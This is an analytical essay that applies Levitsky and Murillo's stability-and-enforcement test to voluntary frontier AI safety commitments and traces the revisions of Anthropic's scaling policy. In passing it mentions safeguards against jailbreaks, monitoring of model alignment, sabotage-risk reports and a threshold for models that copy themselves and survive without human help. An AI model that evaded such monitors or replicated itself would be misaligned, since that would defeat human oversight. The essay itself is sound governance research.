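# Are voluntary frontier AI safety commitments too weak to rely on? Levitsky and Murillo's test of stability and enforcement

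## What AI companies have promised, and the argument that it is too weak

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached. Since 2023 these companies and some of their smaller rivals have made a series of public promises to test models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, protect the models from theft and, in extreme cases, hold a model back. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law required the company to make it.

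Governments have relied heavily on such promises. Six companies signed the most prominent recent one at the White House in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to an alarming run of safety failures. Whether governments can rely on these promises is partly a question about rules in general, and political science has a test for it. In 2009 Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo, comparing the formal rules of states, proposed that a rule is strong to the degree that it lasts and that people follow it in practice.

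### Joint promises to governments

Seven companies made the first joint promise, to the Biden White House, in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Several of these eight are not frontier developers.

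The signatories promised to red-team their models, meaning that staff and outsiders attack a model in search of dangerous behaviour. They promised to work toward sharing information about risks, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to report publicly what each model can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to large social problems. These are all practices, so a company could follow every one of them, find a serious danger, and still release the model without breaking its word.

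The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government added more names in February 2025.

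AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first five cover risk. Each signatory agrees to assess the dangers of its models, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. It also agrees to explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, to say what it will do if a model reaches one, and to keep investing in its ability to do all this. The sixth paragraph covers assigning responsibility and resources inside the company. In the last two, on openness, the company agrees to publish how it is carrying out the commitments, except for sensitive commercial information, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking on it. Every signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

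The strictest commitment is in the fourth paragraph, where the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company therefore does not break its Seoul promise merely by rewriting its safety policy, and anyone who calls the promises unstable has to account for this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the British government quoted in its announcement, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

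At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, frontier companies and Indian firms signed two core commitments, which Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described as voluntary. The commitments concern researching how people use AI and testing models across languages and contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), so they have little to do with catastrophic risk. In August, a White House meeting with the leading developers produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Outsiders cannot assess the framework because the administration has not published it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

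The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the weightiest of the group ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general). The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
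- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees to it that the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

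It also had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place) have agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

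That same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on human-centred AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The Ditchley Foundation, which facilitated the talks, has said they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

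### Company safety frameworks

Most of the detail is in safety frameworks, which each company writes alone. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies with frameworks by March 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists all twelve in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In late 2025, the same list included six companies, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but published no framework.

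The frameworks differ in rigour, but most follow a similar plan. The company chooses a few kinds of catastrophic risk, usually including biological and chemical weapons and often AI that automates AI research. For each risk, it defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which existing protections would no longer be enough, and tests its models to see how close they are to it. Each threshold comes with safeguards, some to limit what users can get out of the model and others to prevent theft of its weights.

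A framework also needs a plan for when a model is ready before its safeguards are. The strictest plan is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards exist. Companies support these commitments with some internal procedures. At Anthropic, for instance, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

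*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of these documents and found the commitments vague enough that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. This vagueness is also a problem for the companies' critics, because if nobody can tell a breach from a kept promise, critics can't show that compliance is poor, only that it is unknown.

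In some places, safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish them. Developers still have wide freedom to decide where to set the thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses them.

### One rule, from threshold to safeguard

Anthropic (2026), which announces the third version of the company's policy, says the original was based on an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. The rule on chemical and biological weapons is the best case to trace in detail, because the company has actually introduced the stricter safeguards it requires.

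A model met the threshold if it could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make such a weapon. Anthropic then had to apply a package of protections it named AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Under the versions of the policy in force until February 2026, it had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get the protections in place in time.

It has proved hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, since a person with the right answers may still fail in the lab. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released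 before they end. The company's policy in doubtful cases has been to assume the risk is high and apply the safeguards, and it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

Anthropic's October 2024 plan, kept in the running log of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers of protection against misuse. First, access controls fit the safeguards to the kind of user, so that a vetted researcher can get more than the general public. Second, classifiers, which are models trained to spot dangerous content, read both the request and the answer in real time and can block either. Third, in a slower check, a model that needs little compute scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Fourth, a response team looks for new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards, and patches them. The security half of the plan includes temporary access to the model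 weights that requires more than one person's approval, a ban on unapproved software, and fake weights planted as bait for intruders.

So the company met its own condition, or could not rule out that it had, and did what it had said it would do. By Anthropic's own account, the policy also led it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have, and the ASL-3 safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations. But it says the safeguards it had in mind for higher levels may be impossible for any one company to put in place, and the 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped the pause commitment. The ASL-3 episode is decent evidence that an if-then rule can change what a company does when the burden of complying is manageable, but it doesn't show what a company would do when that burden is too heavy.

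### Single promises

Companies also make promises beyond the joint texts and the general rules of their own frameworks. The most common is to publish a safety report, or system card, with each new model, describing the threats the company considered, the test results and the safeguards. Other promises are one-off. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached another of its thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

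Promises like this are small, but they are much easier to check than a framework, because the only question is whether the report exists. The company still has some discretion, since it decides which new models "clearly" exceed the old one.

### The five premises

The argument that these promises are too weak to rely on applies Levitsky and Murillo's test to them and reaches a practical conclusion. It has five premises.

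1. A rule is strong to the degree that it is both stable and enforced. Rules that plainly govern behaviour despite constant rewriting or routine disobedience would refute this.
2. The same measure applies to rules that companies write for themselves. This fails if stability or enforcement stops making sense once the author of a rule is also the one who has to obey it.
3. The commitments are unstable. A record of promises that survived when keeping them became costly, or of revisions that preserved the original protection, would show otherwise.
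4. Enforcement of the commitments is poor. Routine compliance would be enough to refute this, even if nobody had the power to punish a breach.
5. Nobody should rely on rules that are weak in both respects. The counterexample would be someone who knows how weak such a rule is and still has good reason to act on the expectation that the company will follow it.

The conclusion needs all five, and the gaps between them are easy to miss. For example, enforcement in Levitsky and Murillo's sense includes compliance that happens without any threat. LaCasse notes that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company will face for missing the accord's deadlines, but this doesn't show that the accord is unenforced. If all six companies have hired real auditors by New Year's Eve, that counts in the accord's favour even if there are no penalties.

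The term "the commitments" also covers documents that change at different rates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the Seoul text, records one update since publication, which only added signatories. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The promises could therefore seem stable or unstable depending on which document one read, and a verdict on one would not apply to the other.

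People tend to treat the fifth premise as obvious, but it may be the most doubtful. Williams and Freund were less worried than others when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause. They prefer a modest promise that the company will keep to a strict one that it will ignore. On that view, weakening a written rule can make it safer to rely on, as long as everyone understands what the rule still requires.

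## What Levitsky and Murillo mean by stability and enforcement

Steven Levitsky, of Harvard, and María Victoria Murillo, of Columbia, treat it as an open question whether any given rule will last and whether people will obey it. They do so in *Variación en la fortaleza institucional* (2010), the Spanish translation of their 2009 article "Variation in Institutional Strength". Political scientists had usually assumed both when they compared the designs of the new constitutions, electoral systems, constitutional courts and central banks that many countries adopted during the 1990s. That assumption is reasonable in the rich democracies where most of the theories come from, but not in much of the rest of the world.

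Chile and Mexico in the 1990s show why the questions matter, because someone who had read only their constitutions would have misjudged which country's president had more power. On paper, Chile's president was among the most powerful in the world and Mexico's was fairly weak. In practice, Mexican presidents dominated a legislature that did little more than approve their decrees, while Chilean presidents negotiated their laws with coalition partners and the opposition.

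### Enforcement

Levitsky and Murillo define enforcement as the degree to which people comply with written rules in practice. It is high where all the relevant actors in a territory either comply routinely or face a high risk of punishment. Enforcement can therefore be high even when nobody punishes violations, provided people routinely follow the rule.

In a footnote, however, Levitsky and Murillo decline to equate enforcement with obedience, because people also obey out of habit, because they think a rule is fair, or because others are obeying. If enforcement meant only the compliance that threats produce, a voluntary promise that every company kept would count as unenforced. That is hard to reconcile with the definition in their main text, and in 2019 they and Daniel Brinks, of the University of Texas, rebuilt the scheme around compliance. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* treats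 a rule as strong if it gets people to meet a demanding standard, and argues that how much policing this takes depends on how willing they are to cooperate.

Both texts draw on the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance. People will pay taxes with little coercion if they think the rules are fair and expect others to pay or be caught. The state can then focus its inspections on the few likely to cheat. Something similar could happen among AI developers, since a company loses less by holding back a model when its rivals are holding theirs back too.

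The other half of the definition, the risk of punishment, also has a problem. In 2000 France passed a law requiring political parties to field equal numbers of male and female candidates, with a fine for those that didn't. The larger and wealthier parties paid the fine instead of complying. Under the 2009 wording, a rule seems to be well enforced if its violators reliably pay a penalty. Brinks and colleagues class the French law as a case of noncompliance, because the big parties behaved much as they would have without it. Their version is better, because a penalty does little to change behavior unless violators would find it worse than obeying.

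### Stability

Levitsky and Murillo call a rule stable if it outlives the conditions that produced it, especially the balance of power and the preferences of the time. If a rule has lasted twenty years under a single government that likes it, that is little evidence that it is stable.

Instability is harder to identify, because even the most durable laws sometimes change. Levitsky and Murillo consider an arrangement unstable if it changes more often than others of similar design that face the same shocks and shifts of power. They give the example of Bolivia and Ecuador, which have had six constitutions since the Second World War, while Mexico has had only one, even though its ruling coalitions and the preferences of its elite changed considerably. Without such a comparison, even several revisions would not establish instability.

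The number of revisions to Anthropic's safety policy, now at version 3.4, is therefore weak evidence of instability by itself. It would have to be compared with how often other developers rewrote their policies while facing the same competition and the same surprises from their models.

Frequent changes to a rule can do harm even when people follow whichever version is in force. Levitsky and Murillo side with Spiller and Tommasi, two scholars of Argentine institutions, who argue that repeated change destroys a rule's credibility and leads people to plan less far ahead. People then find it hard to sustain bargains whose benefits come only later. A safety promise is largely a bargain of this kind, because its most important clauses concern models more dangerous than any the company has when it makes the promise. A promise that lasts only until such a model arrives therefore has little value.

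### The four combinations

A rule can be stable, enforced, both, or neither. Levitsky and Murillo set out these four combinations in a table, shown here with one of their cases in each cell.

| | High enforcement | Low enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| High stability | Strong rules: Mexico's ban on re-election | Lasting rules that people ignore: much of Mexico's 1917 constitution |
| Low stability | Rules that people follow but keep changing: Poland's electoral laws | Weak rules: Bolivia's early constitutions |

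Mexico kept and enforced its ban on re-electing presidents and legislators for nearly all of the twentieth century. For much of that time, its rulers ignored the clauses of the 1917 constitution that called for fair elections, secure tenure for judges and a weak presidency. Presidents left office on time, but each chose his own successor, a regular practice known as the *dedazo*.

One country's constitutional rules can thus fall into two different cells, so judging a company's promises as a group could be misleading. A company could publish every safety report on schedule and still disregard its own rules on when to release a model. Brinks and colleagues prefer to assess sets of rules, though they allow a single rule to stand in for the set. For safety frameworks, it seems wiser to start with single promises, because an average over the whole document could hide the most important one.

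Levitsky and Murillo call Poland's electoral rules unstable, even though people widely followed each set while it lasted and the parties changed them properly, by passing new laws. The parties fought over the electoral law before every election of the first post-communist decade. Poland moved from majority run-offs in 1989 to a proportional system in 1991. In 1993 it changed the formula for turning votes into seats and raised the thresholds for winning them, and by 2001 it had changed the formula again. AI companies might argue that the Seoul text allows them to revise their approach openly. Following that procedure makes a revision legitimate, but a promise that a company revises every few months is still unstable.

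Bolivia's first constitution, of 1826, never took full effect, and the country abolished it within three years. The constitutions of 1831 and 1834 also failed, and others followed in 1839, 1843, 1851 and 1861. General Mariano Melgarejo cancelled the last of these after seizing power in 1864 and later issued his own. At a banquet to celebrate it, he said that he had the old constitution in one pocket and the new one in the other, and that nobody ruled Bolivia but himself. Levitsky and Murillo think that even rules this weak differ slightly from having no rules, because people still have to consider the small chance that someone will apply them.

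High enforcement can make rules less stable, and Levitsky and Murillo argue in *Lessons from Latin America* that limited enforcement is often a source of stability. Enforcing electoral law made it less stable in Argentina, where conservatives had held on to power through fraud between 1930 and 1943. Elections after that were mostly clean, and powerful groups who disliked the results, usually Peronist victories, responded with coups and new electoral rules. Mexico's 1917 constitution also called for honest elections, but it may have lasted partly because the ruling party never had to face them.

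So neither stability nor enforcement is a reliable measure on its own. A safety promise may have gone unchanged for years because nobody ever tried to apply it, and a company may rewrite a promise because it has started to restrict what the company can do. Such a rewrite is a bad sign for the promise's future, but it is also evidence that the promise had been having an effect.

### Why rules are born weak

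Many rules are weak from the start. Levitsky and Murillo attribute this to rule-makers who have no interest in enforcing or sustaining the rules, or who lack the power to do so.

Window-dressing institutions are the clearest case of the first. After the Cold War, poorer governments that depended on Western aid had good reason to hold multi-party elections. In much of Africa and the former Soviet Union, rulers adopted democratic institutions with no intention of giving up control. Window dressing can also be meant for a domestic audience. Brazil's 1946 constitution banned divorce, and one commentator remarked that nobody who voted for the ban denied that it could not stop couples from separating and setting up new households.

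Brinks and colleagues call the benefit in such cases audience value: a government earns credit for passing a law without having to carry it out. This works best when the audience can't easily see violations. International lenders, for instance, tended to judge governments by the rules they adopted, because the lenders often couldn't check what happened afterwards. In their next book, *The Political Origins of Institutional Weakness*, Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo criticize researchers for treating weak rules as a given when they are often a deliberate political strategy.

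The audience for AI safety promises also has trouble checking them, so the same temptation exists. But sincere authors can write weak rules too, for several reasons. Sometimes the people who write the rules don't hold the real power. Guatemala's 1985 constitution declared the army apolitical and obedient and guaranteed human rights, but the army went on controlling the state from its barracks, and President Vinicio Cerezo admitted that he could not enforce those rights. In Gabon, a national conference wrote a multi-party constitution in 1990 with an independent electoral authority and presidential term limits. But the conference could not take control of the state's money or security forces from President Omar Bongo, who dismantled most of the new checks over the following years. Something similar could happen inside a company if the staff who write the safety policy have no say over the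 launch date.

Haste is another cause. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse has argued that when people design a rule slowly, those affected have time to work out its effects and organise for or against it. A rule that survives this process tends to have defenders. When people design a rule quickly, they misjudge its consequences, and it has few supporters once those appear. Anthropic's first policy may have suffered from haste, since the company later doubted that it could put some of the higher safeguards in place alone.

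Levitsky and Murillo also conclude that new rules are more likely to last if the people who write them either win the acceptance of powerful outsiders or defeat them so thoroughly that they cannot come back. Juan Perón used his electoral majority to impose a constitution on Argentina in 1949 without winning over the opposition. His opponents overthrew him six years later and discarded the constitution. The 1994 constitution, which the Peronists negotiated with their main rivals, has fared better.

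When rules change often, people expect them to keep changing. In Argentina after 1930, unions, business leaders and politicians assumed that each new government would scrap the last one's rules, so they put their effort into contacts with the army instead of parties and legislatures. As a result, few of them had much to lose when the rules changed again. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke calls this an instability trap.

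Brinks and colleagues reduce much of this to a comparison of three costs. Someone who dislikes a rule can comply with it at cost S, break it at cost V, or get it changed at cost C. V depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of facing it. The rule is strong if S is the lowest of the three. If V is the lowest, people will tend to break the rule, and if C is the lowest, they will tend to change it.

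Suppose a company has promised to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, which will take another six months. S is six months of lost business. V is the scandal if the company releases the model anyway and someone finds out. C is the effort of publishing a new policy, plus any criticism that follows. Changing a constitution may take a referendum or the consent of a hostile legislature, but a company that writes its own policy can change it without anyone else's agreement, so C will often be the smallest of the three. AI companies are therefore likely to rewrite inconvenient promises more often than they break them. If they do, a clean record of compliance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company may already have removed the promises it was most tempted to break.

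This expectation can fail where outsiders watch the text of a policy closely but hardly watch conduct at all. South American governments seldom enforced their abortion bans but kept them, partly because the Catholic Church intensely opposed any move to legalise abortion. A company in that position would benefit most from leaving its promise in place and ignoring it.

### Measuring enforcement and stability

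Levitsky and Murillo think researchers can measure enforcement by counting violations where these are hard to miss, as when a government packs the supreme court, or where someone can count them reliably, as with unpaid taxes. Counts are misleading for matters such as campaign finance or working conditions, where the number of known violations depends on how closely inspectors and journalists are looking. A closely monitored rule can therefore seem less well enforced than one that nobody monitors. Levitsky and Murillo advise researchers to correct for this by also assessing the monitors' resources, quality and incentives.

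Anyone can see that a safety report is missing, just as anyone can see that a court has been packed. A carelessly run test or a lapse in guarding model weights usually becomes known only if an inspector or an employee reports it, like a breach of labour law inside a factory. Because Anthropic has anonymous reporting and annual outside review, it might accumulate more known breaches than a company with neither, even if it behaved no worse.

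When researchers can't observe conduct directly, they can ask people about it. Levitsky and Murillo are wary of surveys that record only general impressions of whether others obey the law. They prefer studies that ask people about their own conduct, such as Daniel Gingerich's work on political corruption in government agencies in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile. Such studies need some technique for getting honest answers about misconduct.

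An indirect sign can also work well. In rich countries, the legal independence of the central bank is a good predictor of inflation. In developing countries, legal independence is a much weaker predictor, and how often the head of the bank changes is a better one, because frequent turnover suggests that the government isn't respecting the bank's independence. For an AI company, a comparable sign might be how often it replaces the people responsible for its safety policy, though high turnover could have innocent causes.

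Stability is easy to observe but hard to interpret, because a rule can last a long time without ever being tested. Levitsky and Murillo would look for rules that have survived a change of government or a crisis. The market institutions that General Pinochet set up in Chile survived the return to democracy and then the election of centre-left governments, which may be better evidence of their durability than the years they lasted under Pinochet. Argentina's 1994 constitution survived the economic collapse of 2001 and 2002.

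The nearest equivalents for an AI company would be a new chief executive or owner, a rival's sudden lead, a shortage of money, or a government that wants something the policy forbids. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards passed a milder test, since Anthropic itself said the burden they imposed was reasonable.

### Adaptation and instability

Counting changes treats all revisions alike, even though some help a rule last. The 2009 article gives little guidance on telling them apart. In one footnote, Levitsky and Murillo even allow that an institution can be stable while its goals change. That standard would be lenient toward AI companies, because a framework could keep its name and layout, lose most of its purpose, and still count as stable.

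Brinks and colleagues are stricter, because they look at whether a rule still has its effect. If prices double and the legislature doubles the minimum wage, the law keeps its effect, and this adaptation is a sign of strength. If the legislature leaves the wage unchanged, the rule is stable on paper but inflation erodes its effect, as has happened in the United States. Political scientists call this drift. Safety frameworks are exposed to drift because AI improves quickly. Safeguards that could stop a determined amateur in 2024 may not stop one with help from a 2026 model, so a company may have to keep rewriting its policy just to offer the same protection.

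Brinks and colleagues also excuse some changes that may not preserve a rule's effect. They accept amending or replacing a rule when it proves far more burdensome than anyone expected, or when a society's preferences have moved, as when countries extended the vote. This is hard to apply to companies, because a company that drops a promise can nearly always say it has learned that the burden was too great. Anthropic said something close to that in 2026 about its higher safeguards. It may well be right, in which case revising the policy was sensible, but the people the old promise would have protected have still lost that protection. It is clearer to keep "adaptation" for changes that preserve a rule's effect and to call the rest instability, even when there is a good reason for them.

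Brinks and colleagues see signs of instability when governments keep reinstating old rules or pass a series of reforms with opposite aims. The Dominican Republic allowed indefinite re-election of its president until 1994, when it banned immediate re-election. It moved to a two-term limit in 2002, restored the ban in 2009 and returned to two terms in 2015. In their summary of the types of weakness, Brinks and colleagues describe unstable rules as changing unusually often and in contradictory directions.

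That description suits countries where rivals take turns in power. It suits a company less well, because the same leadership could loosen its policy a little every year without ever reversing itself. A better fit is another passage in the same work, where Brinks and colleagues describe a rule that changes until the outcome matches what the people it was meant to constrain wanted. By this standard, the direction of the changes to a safety policy matters at least as much as their number, so ten revisions that each tighten a safeguard would be a poor reason to call the policy weak.

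Levitsky and Murillo give no figure for how much change is too much, because it depends on the context and the kind of rule. They concede that the judgement may even be partly moral. They suggest comparing a rule with the country's own past, with the average elsewhere, or with what would have happened otherwise. Bolivia has averaged about one constitution a decade since independence, which is very unstable for a constitution, though a safety framework that lasted a decade would be unusually stable.

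### Does the test fit promises that companies write for themselves?

All of this concerns states. The argument's second premise, that the same test works for companies, fails on a strict reading of the 2019 text. Brinks and colleagues define a formal institution as a set of "officially sanctioned rules", by which they mean rules that a political community recognises as compulsory. These rules specify who the actors are, what they must or must not do, and what follows if they comply or fail to. A voluntary commitment is not compulsory, and it may leave out the consequences, as the White House accord appears to. Brinks and colleagues class rules that people create and enforce outside official channels as informal, and they warn that measuring the strength of informal rules would require them to rethink what they compare a rule with.

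A more serious objection is that the test seems to need several parties. A legislature writes a law, an agency enforces it, a court interprets it and a mining firm or a taxpayer has to obey. Much of what Levitsky and Murillo say about weakness concerns the gaps between these parties. Under a safety framework, one company writes the rule, has to follow it and decides whether it has done so. One could argue that the company has only announced a plan and isn't under a rule at all, and people don't usually call a plan weak because its author changed it.

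The definition is the lesser problem. In 2009, Levitsky and Murillo defined political institutions more broadly, as rules and procedures devised by people that constrain or enable political behaviour, and said they would concentrate on the written ones. They also applied the test to a private organisation, Argentina's Peronist party, whose internal rules were unstable and poorly enforced. Levitsky has shown how the party changed in less than a decade from a labour party into a patronage machine that could push through radical market reforms. Europe's social democratic parties, whose rules were firmly established, adapted much more slowly to similar pressures. A party writes its own rules, and its own members and leaders decide whether to follow them. This is only one example in one paragraph, and a party's rules at least set some of its members against others. Still, it shows that Levitsky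 and Murillo thought the test could make sense outside the state.

A state's rules often bind their own author. Anti-corruption laws constrain the governments that pass them, and term limits constrain presidents who may be strong enough to remove them. In 2008, President Rafael Correa of Ecuador promoted a constitution with a two-term limit, and near the end of his last term he organised a change that would let him run again in 2021. Melgarejo, with a constitution in each pocket, was the author, subject and judge of his own rules. Stability and enforcement can still be assessed in his case, and his constitutions score about as low as a rule can on both.

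Brinks and colleagues also consider judges who interpret rules to suit the powerful. When Peru's constitution limited Alberto Fujimori to two terms, his supporters in Congress declared that his first term did not count because it had begun under the previous constitution, and the constitutional court let this stand. It is often hard to tell a convenient interpretation from an honest one, but Brinks and colleagues list some signs of a convenient one: the court keeps reversing itself, experts broadly agree that its reading has no technical merit, its readings consistently suit the powerful, or its readings do not outlast the judges who made them. Outsiders could look for most of these signs when a company decides that its new model falls just short of a threshold, provided the company publishes enough of its reasoning.

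The companies chose to present their frameworks as more than plans. They published them, used the word "commitment", and gave undertakings to governments in Seoul. Other people can form expectations around such promises, and Levitsky and Murillo think shaping expectations is one of the main things institutions do. The objection that a framework is only a plan has more force against passages in which a company merely describes what it currently intends, so the test should not be applied to those passages.

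The test is also useful because it doesn't depend on motives. Brinks and colleagues discuss mining companies in South America that support environmental regulation because it opens foreign markets to them or shuts out informal competitors. The strength of the regulation depends on whether the required practices take place, whatever the companies' reasons for supporting it. Similarly, we can check whether an AI company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether it acted out of conscience or for publicity. We also don't need to know whether the tests made anyone safer, because a strong rule can still fail to achieve its intended goal.

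The premise therefore holds, with some adjustments. Compliance carries over to companies almost unchanged. Stability also carries over if we replace coups and elections with the shocks that companies face, although there are few frameworks to compare and all are fairly new. Developers are in one respect easier to compare than countries, because they work in the same industry and face much the same pressures at the same time. The largest difference is that a company can easily rewrite its promise without anyone else's consent. That makes low stability scores likely but doesn't excuse them, since people who rely on the promise bear the consequences either way.

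Stability and enforcement both run continuously from low to high. Levitsky and Murillo divide them into four cells to make their table easy to read, and they never fix a point at which a rule becomes strong. With enough evidence, one could show, for example, that Google DeepMind's framework is more stable than Anthropic's, or that companies keep their promises to publish reports better than their promises to delay models. But the same evidence couldn't establish that any of these commitments is "too weak", because that depends on what someone wants to use the promise for and how much they stand to lose if the company breaks it.

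## Stability: how often the promises change, and in which direction

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best single case for testing the third premise, that the commitments are unstable, because it is the oldest safety framework and the company logs its revisions publicly. The log at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions from 19 September 2023 to 8 July 2026. That is eight revisions, or about one every 4.2 months.

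That figure is slightly out of date because the pace has slowed since July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to version 3.4 as the company's policy on 12 November, and extending the count to that day gives an average of one revision every 4.7 months. The revisions have been unevenly spaced, however. The first version lasted more than a year. After a complete rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic issued four more versions in 134 days, and then none for at least four months.

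### Sorting the revisions

The table sorts the revisions by direction. A revision is "tighter" if Anthropic took on a new duty or made an old one harder to meet, and "looser" if it dropped a duty or made one easier to meet. A "clarification" does neither, and a "replacement" changes so much that a line-by-line comparison is of little use.

| Version | In force from | Days since the last | Main changes | Direction |
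|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | First policy | – |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | New threshold for AI research; new internal reports; rarer and less prescribed testing | Mixed, mostly looser |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrower security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | Pause commitment removed; regular risk reports added | Replacement |
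| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause spelled out | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | More power for an oversight trust | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Weapons threshold revised; rules on extra reports refined | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see full reports; redactions disclosed | Mixed |

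Some of these labels are debatable, and version 2.0 is the hardest to label. Anthropic logged eleven notable changes. Three added to the policy: a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and stronger internal oversight. At least five loosened it. A model able to copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger higher safeguards automatically, only more testing. Anthropic extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It stopped specifying how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. It dropped a duty to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. It also let trusted users and its own staff work under lighter safeguards than the public.

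Another change in version 2.0 could be read as making the policy stricter or weaker. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that each model was still far enough from the thresholds. This puts the burden of proof on the company, but it also means an outsider can no longer point to a named test that the model failed.

Some of the loosening followed directly from missed requirements. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four places where it had not met the policy's literal requirements. It responded to three of them at least partly by changing the text. For example, it had finished one round of testing three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy doubled the interval. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic sensibly explained that short deadlines had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been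 improving the tests. Even so, the change fits what the comparison in the previous section predicts, because changing the rule was easier than meeting it.

The next two revisions came shortly before the stricter ASL-3 safeguards took effect on 22 May 2025. Version 2.1, in force from 31 March, ended Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that commitment, it would soon have had to produce the tests for level four. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved up a level, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That may be true, but the new promise no longer requires Anthropic to produce tests by a deadline, only to reconsider its thresholds. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build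 weapons, so it didn't only loosen the policy.

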